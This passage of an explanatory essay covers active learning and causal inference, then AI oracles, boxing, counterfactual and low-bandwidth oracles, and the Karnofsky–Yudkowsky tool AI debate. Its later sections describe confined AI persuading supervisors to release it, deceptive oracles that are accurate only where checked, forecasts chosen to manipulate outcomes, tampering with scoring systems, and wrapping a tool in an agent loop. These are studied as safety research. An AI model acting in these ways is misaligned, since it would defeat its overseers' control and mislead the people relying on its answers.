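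The advantage can disappear if the clinic changes its rule slightly. Suppose it now calls a result "abnormal" only if it falls inside a narrow band covering a thousandth of the range. The band could be in about 1,000 places, and each question answered "normal" rules out only one of them. The learner will need about 500 questions to have an even chance of finding the band, and Dasgupta proved that no strategy for choosing them avoids this. A band covering a tenth of the range is much easier to find, because about ten random questions should hit it, and the learner can then locate each edge by halving.

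Making up new examples can be more useful than choosing among existing ones. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies rules that divide data in many dimensions with a flat boundary, where the data follow a bell curve in each direction. The learner can get by with many fewer labels if it constructs its own points, but choosing from a supply of existing points doesn't reduce the number much. If one class is rare and the labels are free of errors, the learner can ask about points far from the centre, where it will soon find the rare class. Constructing points is closer to what an experimenter does, since experimenters create situations that might never have arisen otherwise.

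Wrong labels are another problem, because a single one can send a learner that relies on halving into the wrong half. If errors can follow any pattern, active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning, according to earlier results reviewed in *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025). Hanneke has since proved, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, that active learning always needs fewer labels. The fraction it needs, compared with passive learning, is proportional to the error rate of the best available rule, so cleaner data bring a bigger saving. But that fraction stays the same as the learner aims for greater accuracy, whereas in the cut-off example the advantage keeps growing.

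In practice the gain can be slight. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a small image classifier on three collections of pictures, adding 500 labels at a time. Letting an algorithm choose the pictures improved average accuracy by only 1–4% over choosing them at random. Methods that need less computation, such as altering the pictures to create extra examples or starting from a network that had already learned from other images, improved it by up to 60%. Some selection algorithms still helped a little when combined with these methods. The algorithms could choose only among photographs that people had already taken, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of creating new situations.

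The benefit of choosing one's own data ranges from a hundredfold saving to almost nothing, depending on the problem. These results should temper the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will think better partly because they choose their own data. The learner at the clinic needed only to ask questions and get answers, which a machine with no power to act can also do.

### Telling causes from correlations

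Choosing examples makes learning faster, but experiments can also reveal things a passive observer would never find out. Suppose an unfamiliar control panel has two lights, X and Y. Each light is on half the time, and they match 80% of the time.

X might come on at random and cause Y to come on 80% of the time. Y might drive X in the same way. Or a hidden switch might drive both, with X following it perfectly and Y following it 80% of the time. All three explanations produce exactly the same percentages, so no amount of watching the panel could show which is correct.

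An experimenter can hold light X on and watch light Y. If X drives Y, Y will be on 80% of the time. If Y drives X, holding X on won't affect Y, which will still be on half the time. A few dozen trials would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

| | Y is on when an observer sees X on | Y is on when someone holds X on | X is on when someone holds Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
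| Y drives X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden switch drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Statisticians write the probability in the first column as P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and the one in the second as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that somebody set the value from outside. If Y drives X, the probability of any combination of lights is P(Y) × P(X | Y). Holding X on makes it independent of Y, so the second factor drops out and the probability in the second column is P(Y = 1), which is 0.5.

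The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this notation, sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first is association, such as how likely Y is to be on if I see that X is on. The second is intervention, such as how likely Y is to be on if I turn X on. The third is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, given that both lights are on now, would Y have been off if X had been off?

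Even perfect experiments can fail to show what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that light X controls light Y. Y might copy X except when a random fault flips it, which happens 20% of the time. Or Y might copy X perfectly 60% of the time, be stuck on 20% of the time and be stuck off the other 20%. Every experiment on X gives the same results in both cases. But if both lights are on, Y would certainly have been off without X under the first mechanism, while under the second the chance is only 75%, because Y is stuck on in a quarter of such cases.

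In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. It shows that complete knowledge of one level is almost always insufficient to answer all the questions at the level above. Richens and Everitt (2024) explain in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that someone who could answer every observational question would still almost always be unable to answer every interventional one. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions depend on an exact balance of numbers that would have zero probability of arising if the numbers were drawn at random.

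Pearl concluded that statistical learning systems are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations". The theorem strictly limits what anyone can infer from observational data without further assumptions. But it concerns the kind of data a learner has, and the table of lights would be the same whether the learner held X on or a technician did so and recorded the results.

### How many experiments are enough?

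The lights needed at most two experiments, but a scientist may be studying dozens of genes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how the number of experiments grows with the number of variables, N. An "experiment" here means a series of trials in which the experimenter sets certain variables at random and records the rest. If the experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments, but if any number can be randomised together, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For 16 variables, that means 15 experiments in the first case and 5 in the second.

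The saving comes from choosing which variables to randomise together. The experimenter gives each of the 16 variables a different four-digit code of 0s and 1s. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. That experiment shows whether the randomised variable directly affects the other.

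The variable with the code 1111 is randomised in all four experiments. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so these experiments cannot reveal what affects 1111. The most efficient plan therefore needs a fifth "experiment" that observes all 16 variables without randomising any of them. If 1111 turns out to have a direct link with a variable it does not affect, that variable must affect 1111.

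Practical limits on each experiment raise the number of experiments needed again. If the experimenter can randomise at most four of the 16 variables at once, the formula Eberhardt and colleagues derived gives seven experiments, and if the limit is two, it gives 11. All these figures rest on assumptions that real laboratories rarely satisfy in full: no hidden common causes or feedback loops, no bias in the selection of cases, and enough trials in each experiment to establish exactly which variables are related.

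Observation can do better than the worst case when two causes act on the same effect. A car needs both fuel and a charged battery to start, and across all cars, fuel level and battery charge are mostly unrelated. Among cars that won't start, though, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. This pattern shows, without any experiment, that fuel and battery charge affect whether a car starts. It doesn't help when every variable is directly linked to every other, which is why the worst case is so demanding.

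The five-experiment plan depends only on the codes, so the experimenter could write it down before seeing any results. A learner could therefore do just as well by reading the results of someone else who followed the plan.

### Reading about other people's experiments

One of the two ways to get around the limits of observation is to make assumptions about how causes work. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that a learner can often work out which of two things causes the other if the effect is a curved function of its cause plus random noise unrelated to that cause. Suppose fertiliser makes plants grow taller, with the same scatter in height at every dose. The scatter in dose will then usually vary with height, which shows that the fertiliser is the cause. The method fails for the two lights, whose figures are symmetrical, and it can give a confident wrong answer if the assumption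 is false.

The other way is to use records of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that data received passively can still come from interventions. An experiment's results remain evidence about causes for someone who only reads the paper. Text on the internet includes many scientific articles, as well as many accounts of programmers changing a line of code to see whether the error goes away.

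Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford tested whether a system could learn how to experiment from such records. They generated random networks of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the connections, and chose the best way to make one variable as large as possible. They trained a neural network only to imitate records of the expert, so it ran no experiments of its own during training.

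D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the test it was on the route that influenced E most strongly. The network ran its experiments, found the new connection and used it to score close to the best possible result. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

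A second test had ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered. The network learned to experiment on those five alone, including on combinations that had not appeared in training, so it is less likely to have merely memorised a routine.

The same group tested a language model called Chinchilla, which had learned only to predict text. It had to choose which object to alter, observe the result, and work out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Its instructions included four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. The model could often identify the third feature when that was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Explanations may help because they show which of several possible causes the experimenter thought was responsible.

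This is good evidence that a learner can pick up the method of experimenting by reading. But Lampinen and colleagues found that their network still had to intervene during the test, so the study doesn't show that reading can replace experiments in a new case. The networks of causes in the study were also small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expected that active training would usually produce more reliable strategies, and cited studies of people, animals and machines in which it was much more efficient.

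### When a model mistakes its own choices for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, to explain one way a passively trained model can go wrong once it begins to act. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert, in which opening a box always leads to a prize, but nothing in the records shows that the expert knew where it was.

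The model correctly predicts that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. But it then treats its choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked, when the right answer is 1/2. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, so that choosing a box doesn't change the probabilities the model assigns to the prize's location.

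The mistake gets worse over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, where the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies those odds by six. Together, the loss and the choice double the odds, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best each time it plays it and loses.

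Ortega and colleagues showed three runs of 20 plays for each of two ways a model can update on its own choices. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it got stuck on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it settled mostly on the best machine in all three. The researchers thought language models could make the same mistake, because a model predicts each new sentence from text that includes its earlier ones. If it guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat the guess as information about the menu.

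The problem is small when the model can infer what the expert knew from what it sees. This is probably why Lampinen's imitators avoided it, since their expert learned what it needed through experiments that appeared in the records. More records won't help when experts rely on something the records leave out. Ortega and colleagues' solution was to let the model act during training while an expert says what they would have done in its place, but this requires an expert available to answer.

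A machine that never acts can still make this error when its users ask it for advice. Suppose a visitor who has no idea where the prize is asks what will happen if she opens box 1. The records suggest that she will certainly win, but that is wrong for her. Anyone who asks a predictor for advice is asking about an intervention, so the predictor has to distinguish interventions from observations even if it never opens a box itself.

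### What capable agents must know

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved two theorems that readers could easily take to show that intelligence requires agency. The first, by Richens and Everitt, concerns a system that makes good decisions when its surroundings change. In the ideal case, the system makes the best possible decision after every possible change to a single variable and every random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt proved that its decisions then almost always contain enough information to reconstruct all the causes of whatever it is trying to achieve, and how those causes affect one another.

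The two lights show how the reconstruction works. The system must bet on whether Y is on without seeing either light. It is told that someone has held Y off with probability q, and has otherwise held X on. If X turns Y on 80% of the time, the chance that Y is on is 0.8 × (1 − q), which falls to 0.5 when q reaches 0.375. The system should bet on "on" until that point and then switch. An observer who sees where it switches can calculate the 0.8. If X had no effect on Y, the system would stop betting on "on" as soon as q rose above zero.

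Real systems make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved an approximate version. When a system's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the shortfall. They proved the converse as well, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for making good decisions after such changes. The theorems assume that the best decision depends on the surroundings and that the decision itself does not alter them. Richens and Everitt expect the second assumption could be dropped. As the theorems stand, their "agent" could be a program that only classifies pictures or places bets, which is not an agent in the narrow sense used for questions of safety.

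The second theorem is about systems that really do act. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps. They assume that the agent can see the complete state of its surroundings, that there are finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the rules do not change. A "world model" here means an estimate of the probability P that a given action will turn one state into another. They proved that anyone who knows how the agent chooses can recover each of these probabilities with an error of at most

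√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one could. For such an agent and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues, because a competent agent will usually go for the one that is more likely to succeed.

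This counts against Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, at least for machines with long and varied goals. But Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the result of its next action need not contain any information about these probabilities. A simple robot that only avoids the nearest wall can manage without a model, much as Kirsh's criticism of Brooks would suggest.

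Both theorems show that a capable agent must contain a model of the world, but not that a system with such a model must be an agent. Richens and colleagues mention proposals for passive systems that would be "essentially world models", and their theorem doesn't rule these out.

The theorems imply that if the training data fit two different causal explanations, no training method can reliably produce a system that copes with changes for which the explanations predict different results. Richens and Everitt make this point about learning from observations of two variables, as when someone can only watch the two lights. An agent may need less causal knowledge to achieve new goals in familiar surroundings than to cope with changed surroundings, because it may be able to predict the result of each action without knowing which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

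### Who has to run the experiment?

Choosing an experiment, carrying it out and learning from the results are separate jobs that different systems can do. Even the agent that Richens and colleagues used to test their theorem learned from a record of random actions, rather than actions it chose, in an artificial world with 20 states. It became better at achieving long sequences of goals as the record grew. Random actions are good for learning about causes because no hidden factor could have influenced them.

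In a large and complicated world, a learner acting at random would waste most of its effort on things that don't matter, and records of past experiments cover only what somebody thought worth trying. A passive learner is weakest when none of those experiments can answer a new question, though it could still suggest an experiment for people to run, as some models now do. Richens and colleagues note that where nobody can model an environment well in advance, an agent has to learn as it acts, and how fast it can interact with its surroundings will then limit its progress.

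So a general AI may well need data from interventions, but nothing in this mathematics requires it to intervene itself. It needs someone to run the right experiments and report them honestly, including what the experimenters knew when they made their choices. On a question nobody has studied, it can learn only as fast as those people work.

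## Sealed machines that only answer questions (1993–2017)

A machine that leaves its experiments to people doesn't need to act on the world itself. Its developers could keep it in a computer with no outside connection and let nothing out except answers to questions. Writers on AI risk call such a machine an oracle. The idea appeals to people who expect machines to become much smarter than their makers, because confinement is supposed to keep people safe even if the machine has the wrong goals. In the 1980s Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use it safely.

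In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he thought confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. If a captor took one minute to read a note, the prisoner would have almost two years to write the next. Vinge had little doubt that a prisoner with that much time would find some "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

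The prisoner in the story wants to leave and has plenty of time between notes, but a machine need not have either the wish or the time. A program runs only when someone runs it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later suggested loading a single question, capping the number of computing steps and resetting the machine after each answer. Vinge also accepted that speed is not the same as insight, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never have a human idea. The worry is more serious if the machine is cleverer as well as faster than the people confining it, because they may not understand the advice they are checking.

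In 2010 David Chalmers considered a stricter seal, in which developers would raise an AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out. He concluded that a perfect seal would be pointless, because people could learn nothing from the system without observing it, and whatever they observed could change what they did. An AI that understood people well enough could show them things that would make them release it. Developers would therefore also have to keep information about people out of the simulated world.

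That would greatly limit what the machine could do. Without knowing anything about people, it might still prove theorems or design an aircraft wing, but it couldn't forecast an election or work out why patients stop taking their tablets. Today's language models are nearly the opposite of this ideal, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers thought no seal would hold a vastly superior intelligence that wanted to escape, but that an imperfect seal was still worth having early on, while developers studied weaker systems. He added that if the systems were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, though the developers could slow that world down.

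A little evidence about how well human supervisors would do comes from informal role-playing experiments, in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, playing the supervisor, to let it out. The "oracles" succeeded surprisingly often. But the supervisors knew they were playing a game and that nobody's safety depended on it, so the results are a poor guide to how trained staff would behave. They do suggest that a supervisor's promise not to release the oracle is a weak safeguard by itself.

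### How much an answer can carry

The first long study of the proposal was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. They examined various ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites them for the point that isolation guarantees little if the machine's goals conflict with its users'.

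One way to tighten the confinement is to allow fewer possible answers. If a machine must choose one of n answers, its choice carries at most log₂(n) bits of information.

| Permitted answer | Number of possible answers | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A probability in whole per cent | 101 | 6.7 |
| One of 1,000 companies | 1,000 | 10 |
| Any 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁸⁰ | 266 |

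Restricting the machine's answers limits both what the supervisor can learn and what the machine can use to influence the supervisor. A "yes" can't contain a persuasive argument or an explanation. An investor who receives one name out of 1,000 doesn't find out why the oracle picked it. There are about as many possible twenty-word sequences as atoms in the observable universe, though most would be gibberish. Bostrom suggested asking an oracle to describe any serious flaw in a proposed AI design in twenty words, but still warned against asking an untrusted oracle many such questions.

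Small answers also add up, since twenty replies of "yes" or "no" can pick out one option from more than a million. The number of bits in an answer doesn't determine how much harm it can do. If people ask whether a reactor is safe to restart, a wrong "yes" could do more damage than an inaccurate encyclopedia. A narrow channel therefore protects people from persuasion better than from bad advice.

Supervisors can allow a wider channel if they can check what comes through it. Bostrom proposed testing a random sample of answers. If one answer in 20 is wrong, 60 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. This doesn't help with answers that nobody can check, because a deceptive system could be accurate only where it expected checks. He also proposed building several oracles that could not communicate and trusting an answer only if they all gave it. Such oracles would agree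 more easily on the truth than on the same misleading answer, because there are many ways to mislead. But oracles that had learned from the same data could easily make the same mistake.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with three other kinds of machine. Suppose people want a malaria vaccine. An oracle tells them how to make one when they ask. A genie makes the vaccine on command and then waits for its next order. A sovereign has a standing mandate, such as improving human health, and chooses its own projects. A tool has no goals and calculates candidate vaccines the way a spreadsheet calculates a sum.

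These types overlap. An oracle could supply the program code for a genie, and a genie could act as an oracle if people only ordered it to answer questions. A genie that understood its owner well enough to follow the intention behind an order could probably predict the next order too, which would make it nearly a sovereign. Bostrom concluded that the types differ mainly in which precautions people can take. An oracle is the easiest to seal in. Sealing in a genie makes little sense, because its owners could instead ask for a blueprint of what they want, inspect the design and build it themselves.

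An order to stop will have no effect on a genie whose final goal has become carrying out its current order, so being able to give that order doesn't necessarily make a genie safer than a sovereign. Some genies might describe the likely results and ask for approval before acting. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, says such a preview probably wouldn't catch the worst mistakes. The machine has to leave out almost everything about the future it describes, and if it is wrong about what people value, it won't be able to pick out the details that matter to them.

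Bostrom thought that tools, an idea associated with the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, were no safer. To replace a general intelligence, a tool would need to search through a huge range of solutions, and it might find one that met its users' stated criterion in a way they would hate. If the users carried out that solution without noticing the problem, the result would be the same as if the machine had done so itself. The tool might also need to manage its search, and a sufficiently clever way of doing that could include acquiring more computers.

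Bostrom's best evidence came from electronics. Researchers used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones, to find a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal. They left out the capacitor, a part engineers considered indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its own board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The search had no goals beyond its scoring rule, and nobody had given the board a sensor. The result shows that designers can be wrong about what a sealed device can sense, though it falls far short of showing that such a device could seize computers.

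Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, went further and denied that an oracle could do without goals. He argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a machine must aim at answering questions, and that this aim leads to smaller ones, such as choosing efficient methods, improving its own code and acquiring information. He was right that an oracle must direct its own thinking. But a program looking for a proof can rank possible next steps without ranking states of the world, so directing its own thinking does not by itself give a machine a reason to interfere with anything outside it. It has such a reason when its score depends on outside events that its answers can change.

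### A forecast that breaks a bank

Forecasting is the obvious job for an oracle, and it creates that kind of score. Suppose a widely trusted oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this year. If the forecast is 10%, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails 10% of the time. If the forecast is 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are self-confirming, because publishing either one makes it correct.

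The developers measure accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Lower is better. If the forecast p is also the true probability, the expected loss is

−p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This comes to about 0.33 for the forecast of 10% and 0.06 for the forecast of 99%. The second is lower because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. Training that rewards low loss will therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank, even though the oracle has said nothing false and was not given a goal of harming banks. *underspecification of oracle ai* argues more generally that an accuracy score rewards answers that make the world more predictable, which can be dangerous even when the forecast doesn't quite come true.

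So an answer can be an action in a fairly strong sense, because the system selects it from several options and the answer's effects help determine which option scores best. This applies when developers keep training a system on what happened after people read its forecasts, but not when a model learns only from existing text.

The best-scoring forecast may not be honest. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards forecasters for reporting exactly what they believe, as long as the report can't affect the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when the report can affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that in such cases the report with the best expected score generally differs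 from what the forecaster believes.

A second bank's chance of failure is 5% plus half of whatever the oracle publishes. Only a forecast of 10% is self-confirming, and its expected loss is again 0.33. If the oracle publishes 2%, the real chance falls to 6% and the expected loss to about 0.25, so the oracle scores better by telling depositors that the risk is a third of what it really is.

Better scoring rules can help. Chan constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, with two outcomes and a forecast of limited influence, some rules bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one. They also proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Honest forecasting would still not be enough to protect the first bank, because 10% and 99% are both honest forecasts there.

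### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive altogether. They assumed a worst case in which the machine was arbitrarily intelligent, escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

Their "counterfactual oracle" first commits itself to an answer. A random device then hides a small share of the answers, say one in a hundred. When it hides an answer, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the oracle. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone looks at the answer. The reward is

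R = I_E · S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity the oracle is asked to forecast, o is its answer and S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)². E is the event that the device hides the answer, and I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is zero when people read the answer, the oracle can raise its expected reward only by being accurate when the answer is hidden. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

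Suppose the first bank fails 10% of the time when depositors hear no forecast. If the answer stays hidden, a forecast of 10% still has an expected loss of 0.33. A forecast of 99% can no longer start a run, so its expected loss rises to about 4.15. The oracle now does much better by giving the harmless forecast. It would also gain nothing by writing an answer designed to secure its release, since it gets zero whenever people see what it wrote.

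Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts. An oracle that aimed for accuracy after publication would have forecast 10.5 for the same company, which would then have made 10.5. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test security, because this network could not have manipulated anyone.

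A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen without its forecast, and readers have to remember this. That is inconvenient for investors but useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. If regulators rescue a bank after hearing a warning that it will fail, a counterfactual oracle is not penalized for the failed prediction, as an ordinary oracle would be.

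The method scores only hidden answers, so if the device hides one answer in a hundred, operators must ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model that the machine uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The machine then needs a good enough model of what would happen without its forecast. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explained that the basic design also works with a plain sequence predictor, so it does not require a machine that seeks rewards.

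A counterfactual oracle can't answer some questions. It can't predict whether a medical treatment will work unless doctors test the treatment when the oracle's answer stays hidden. It also can't usefully recommend a plan for saving the bank, because nobody can follow a hidden plan, so there is no result to score. The automatic scorer needs a precise question and must wait for the outcome, so the oracle can't handle vague requests, and training it on forecasts for the next century is impractical.

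Operators must also do without any answer that is hidden. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first is now predicting a world in which people have read the second one's forecast, and the self-confirming forecasts can return. The scoring system is another weak point. *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, asks how anyone could secure it against a superintelligence. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed it was secure. A program that checks whether a bank has closed should be easier to protect than a human reader, but an oracle that could tamper with it could again earn rewards without being accurate.

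### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers they believe are safe. The list might contain the names of 1,000 companies, with the oracle predicting which one's shares will do best over the next week. Its reward runs from 1 for naming the best performer down to 0 for naming the worst. Each reward must depend only on the current answer, because an oracle that could gain from later events might give a series of harmless answers that together formed a dangerous message.

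This limits persuasion, but it doesn't prevent the bank run. Suppose the oracle may say only whether the bank will fail, and that "yes" has the same effect as the 99% forecast and "no" the same effect as the 10% forecast. "Yes" will be right 99% of the time and "no" only 90% of the time, so a single bit is enough to cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended asking questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers. Questions about the weather would qualify, but questions about the price of a share that many people will buy on the oracle's advice might not.

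The low-bandwidth design can handle some requests for advice that the counterfactual design cannot. A foundation that wants to know which research project to fund can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation can judge this entirely subjectively, but it has to pay for both projects to make the comparison.

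Splitting a long answer between several oracles brings back the danger. Suppose operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Unless they can check and score the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The design therefore works best for problems that people can break into small steps and verify one at a time.

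### The oracle's owner

These precautions protect people from the machine but not from its owner. Even if the oracle were perfectly sealed and honest, someone who saw the bank forecast before everyone else could bet against the bank and then publish the forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor that never forms goals instead of locking up a finished superintelligence, but its safety argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people.

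Bostrom did not rank oracles as clearly safer than sovereigns, partly because he thought a superintelligent oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. Designers could in principle build a sovereign that favoured nobody and resisted any attempt to change its purpose. That would be a risky way to prevent misuse, because nobody could correct the machine if its purpose turned out to be wrong.

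Access is a problem even when nobody means harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes that any real oracle will have limited resources, so its makers must choose which users it serves. It also asks which side an AI should favour if its advice to an apparent defender would be enough to sabotage the attacker. Bostrom mentioned oracles that refuse to answer when they predict that answering would lead to disaster. Such a rule could restrain a reckless customer, but an owner who controls the program could remove the rule.

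## Whether advisers lose out to machines that act (2011–2016)

Designers of oracles assume the machine may try to escape and look for ways to confine it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that anyone needed to build such a machine. He had been assessing the Singularity Institute, the small research group where Yudkowsky worked, and thought it assumed in its warnings that an advanced AI would be an agent. He observed that most software works out an answer and shows it to somebody.

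Karnofsky first tried out the idea on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, in a phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He published the full version a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

### A planner that stops before the last step

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

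Karnofsky described such software as working in two steps. It calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D, and then shows the user A, its likely results and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose which kind of machine to build. IBM's quiz program Watson, for example, gave its answers aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its best guesses with a score beside each.

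Karnofsky distinguished this "tool" from a boxed oracle, which has goals and might lie to achieve them. A tool might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but neither of its steps gives it a reason to mislead the user. He considered tools dangerous but much safer than agents. In the emails to Tallinn, he worried most that an owner would use a tool to seize power.

Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. Some people expected general intelligence to come from a program rewriting itself. He replied that developers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and take out a new tool. Others said that a machine has to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed and, if it needed more, explain what people should collect and why. People could later let the tool take steps that had proved safe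 without their approval.

He also considered that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy was to stop such people. His argument is a reasonable criticism of the institute's research, but it doesn't show that cautious developers could keep up with reckless ones.

Tallinn had already pointed out that someone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was probably trivial. He had also written that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the two, which he called neither easy nor tempting.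 It was difficult, but the companies that now run driverless taxis found it worth doing. Karnofsky's case for safety requires that programmers can easily separate planning from acting, but if they can, somebody else can easily reconnect the two.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The program Karnofsky sketched for Tallinn checked every possible action in turn. Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that no real planner could work like that. A plan of 20 decisions with ten options each has 10²⁰ possible versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Planners therefore use shortcuts to decide which plans to examine, and their recommendations depend on the shortcuts as well as on the goal.

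Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers spent 15 years proving that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody could have done this by intuition. He inferred that a tool able to out-plan people in general would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is very different from comparing roads.

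Unlike a program that searches for a proof, Karnofsky's tool ranks predicted states of the world. An agent does the same, and the tool is safer than an agent only because of its last instruction.

People also have to judge the plan. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, and its users might be unable to confirm even how the protein would fold. Yudkowsky treated this as an answer that people would have to take on faith, but a laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells, then on animals, without understanding why the tool recommended it. Plans that nobody can try out on a small scale, such as a new monetary policy, are much harder to judge.

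Demanding plans that people can understand, the obvious remedy, requires something to decide what to tell them. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A machine describing these plans would mention the music only if it knew that people value it.

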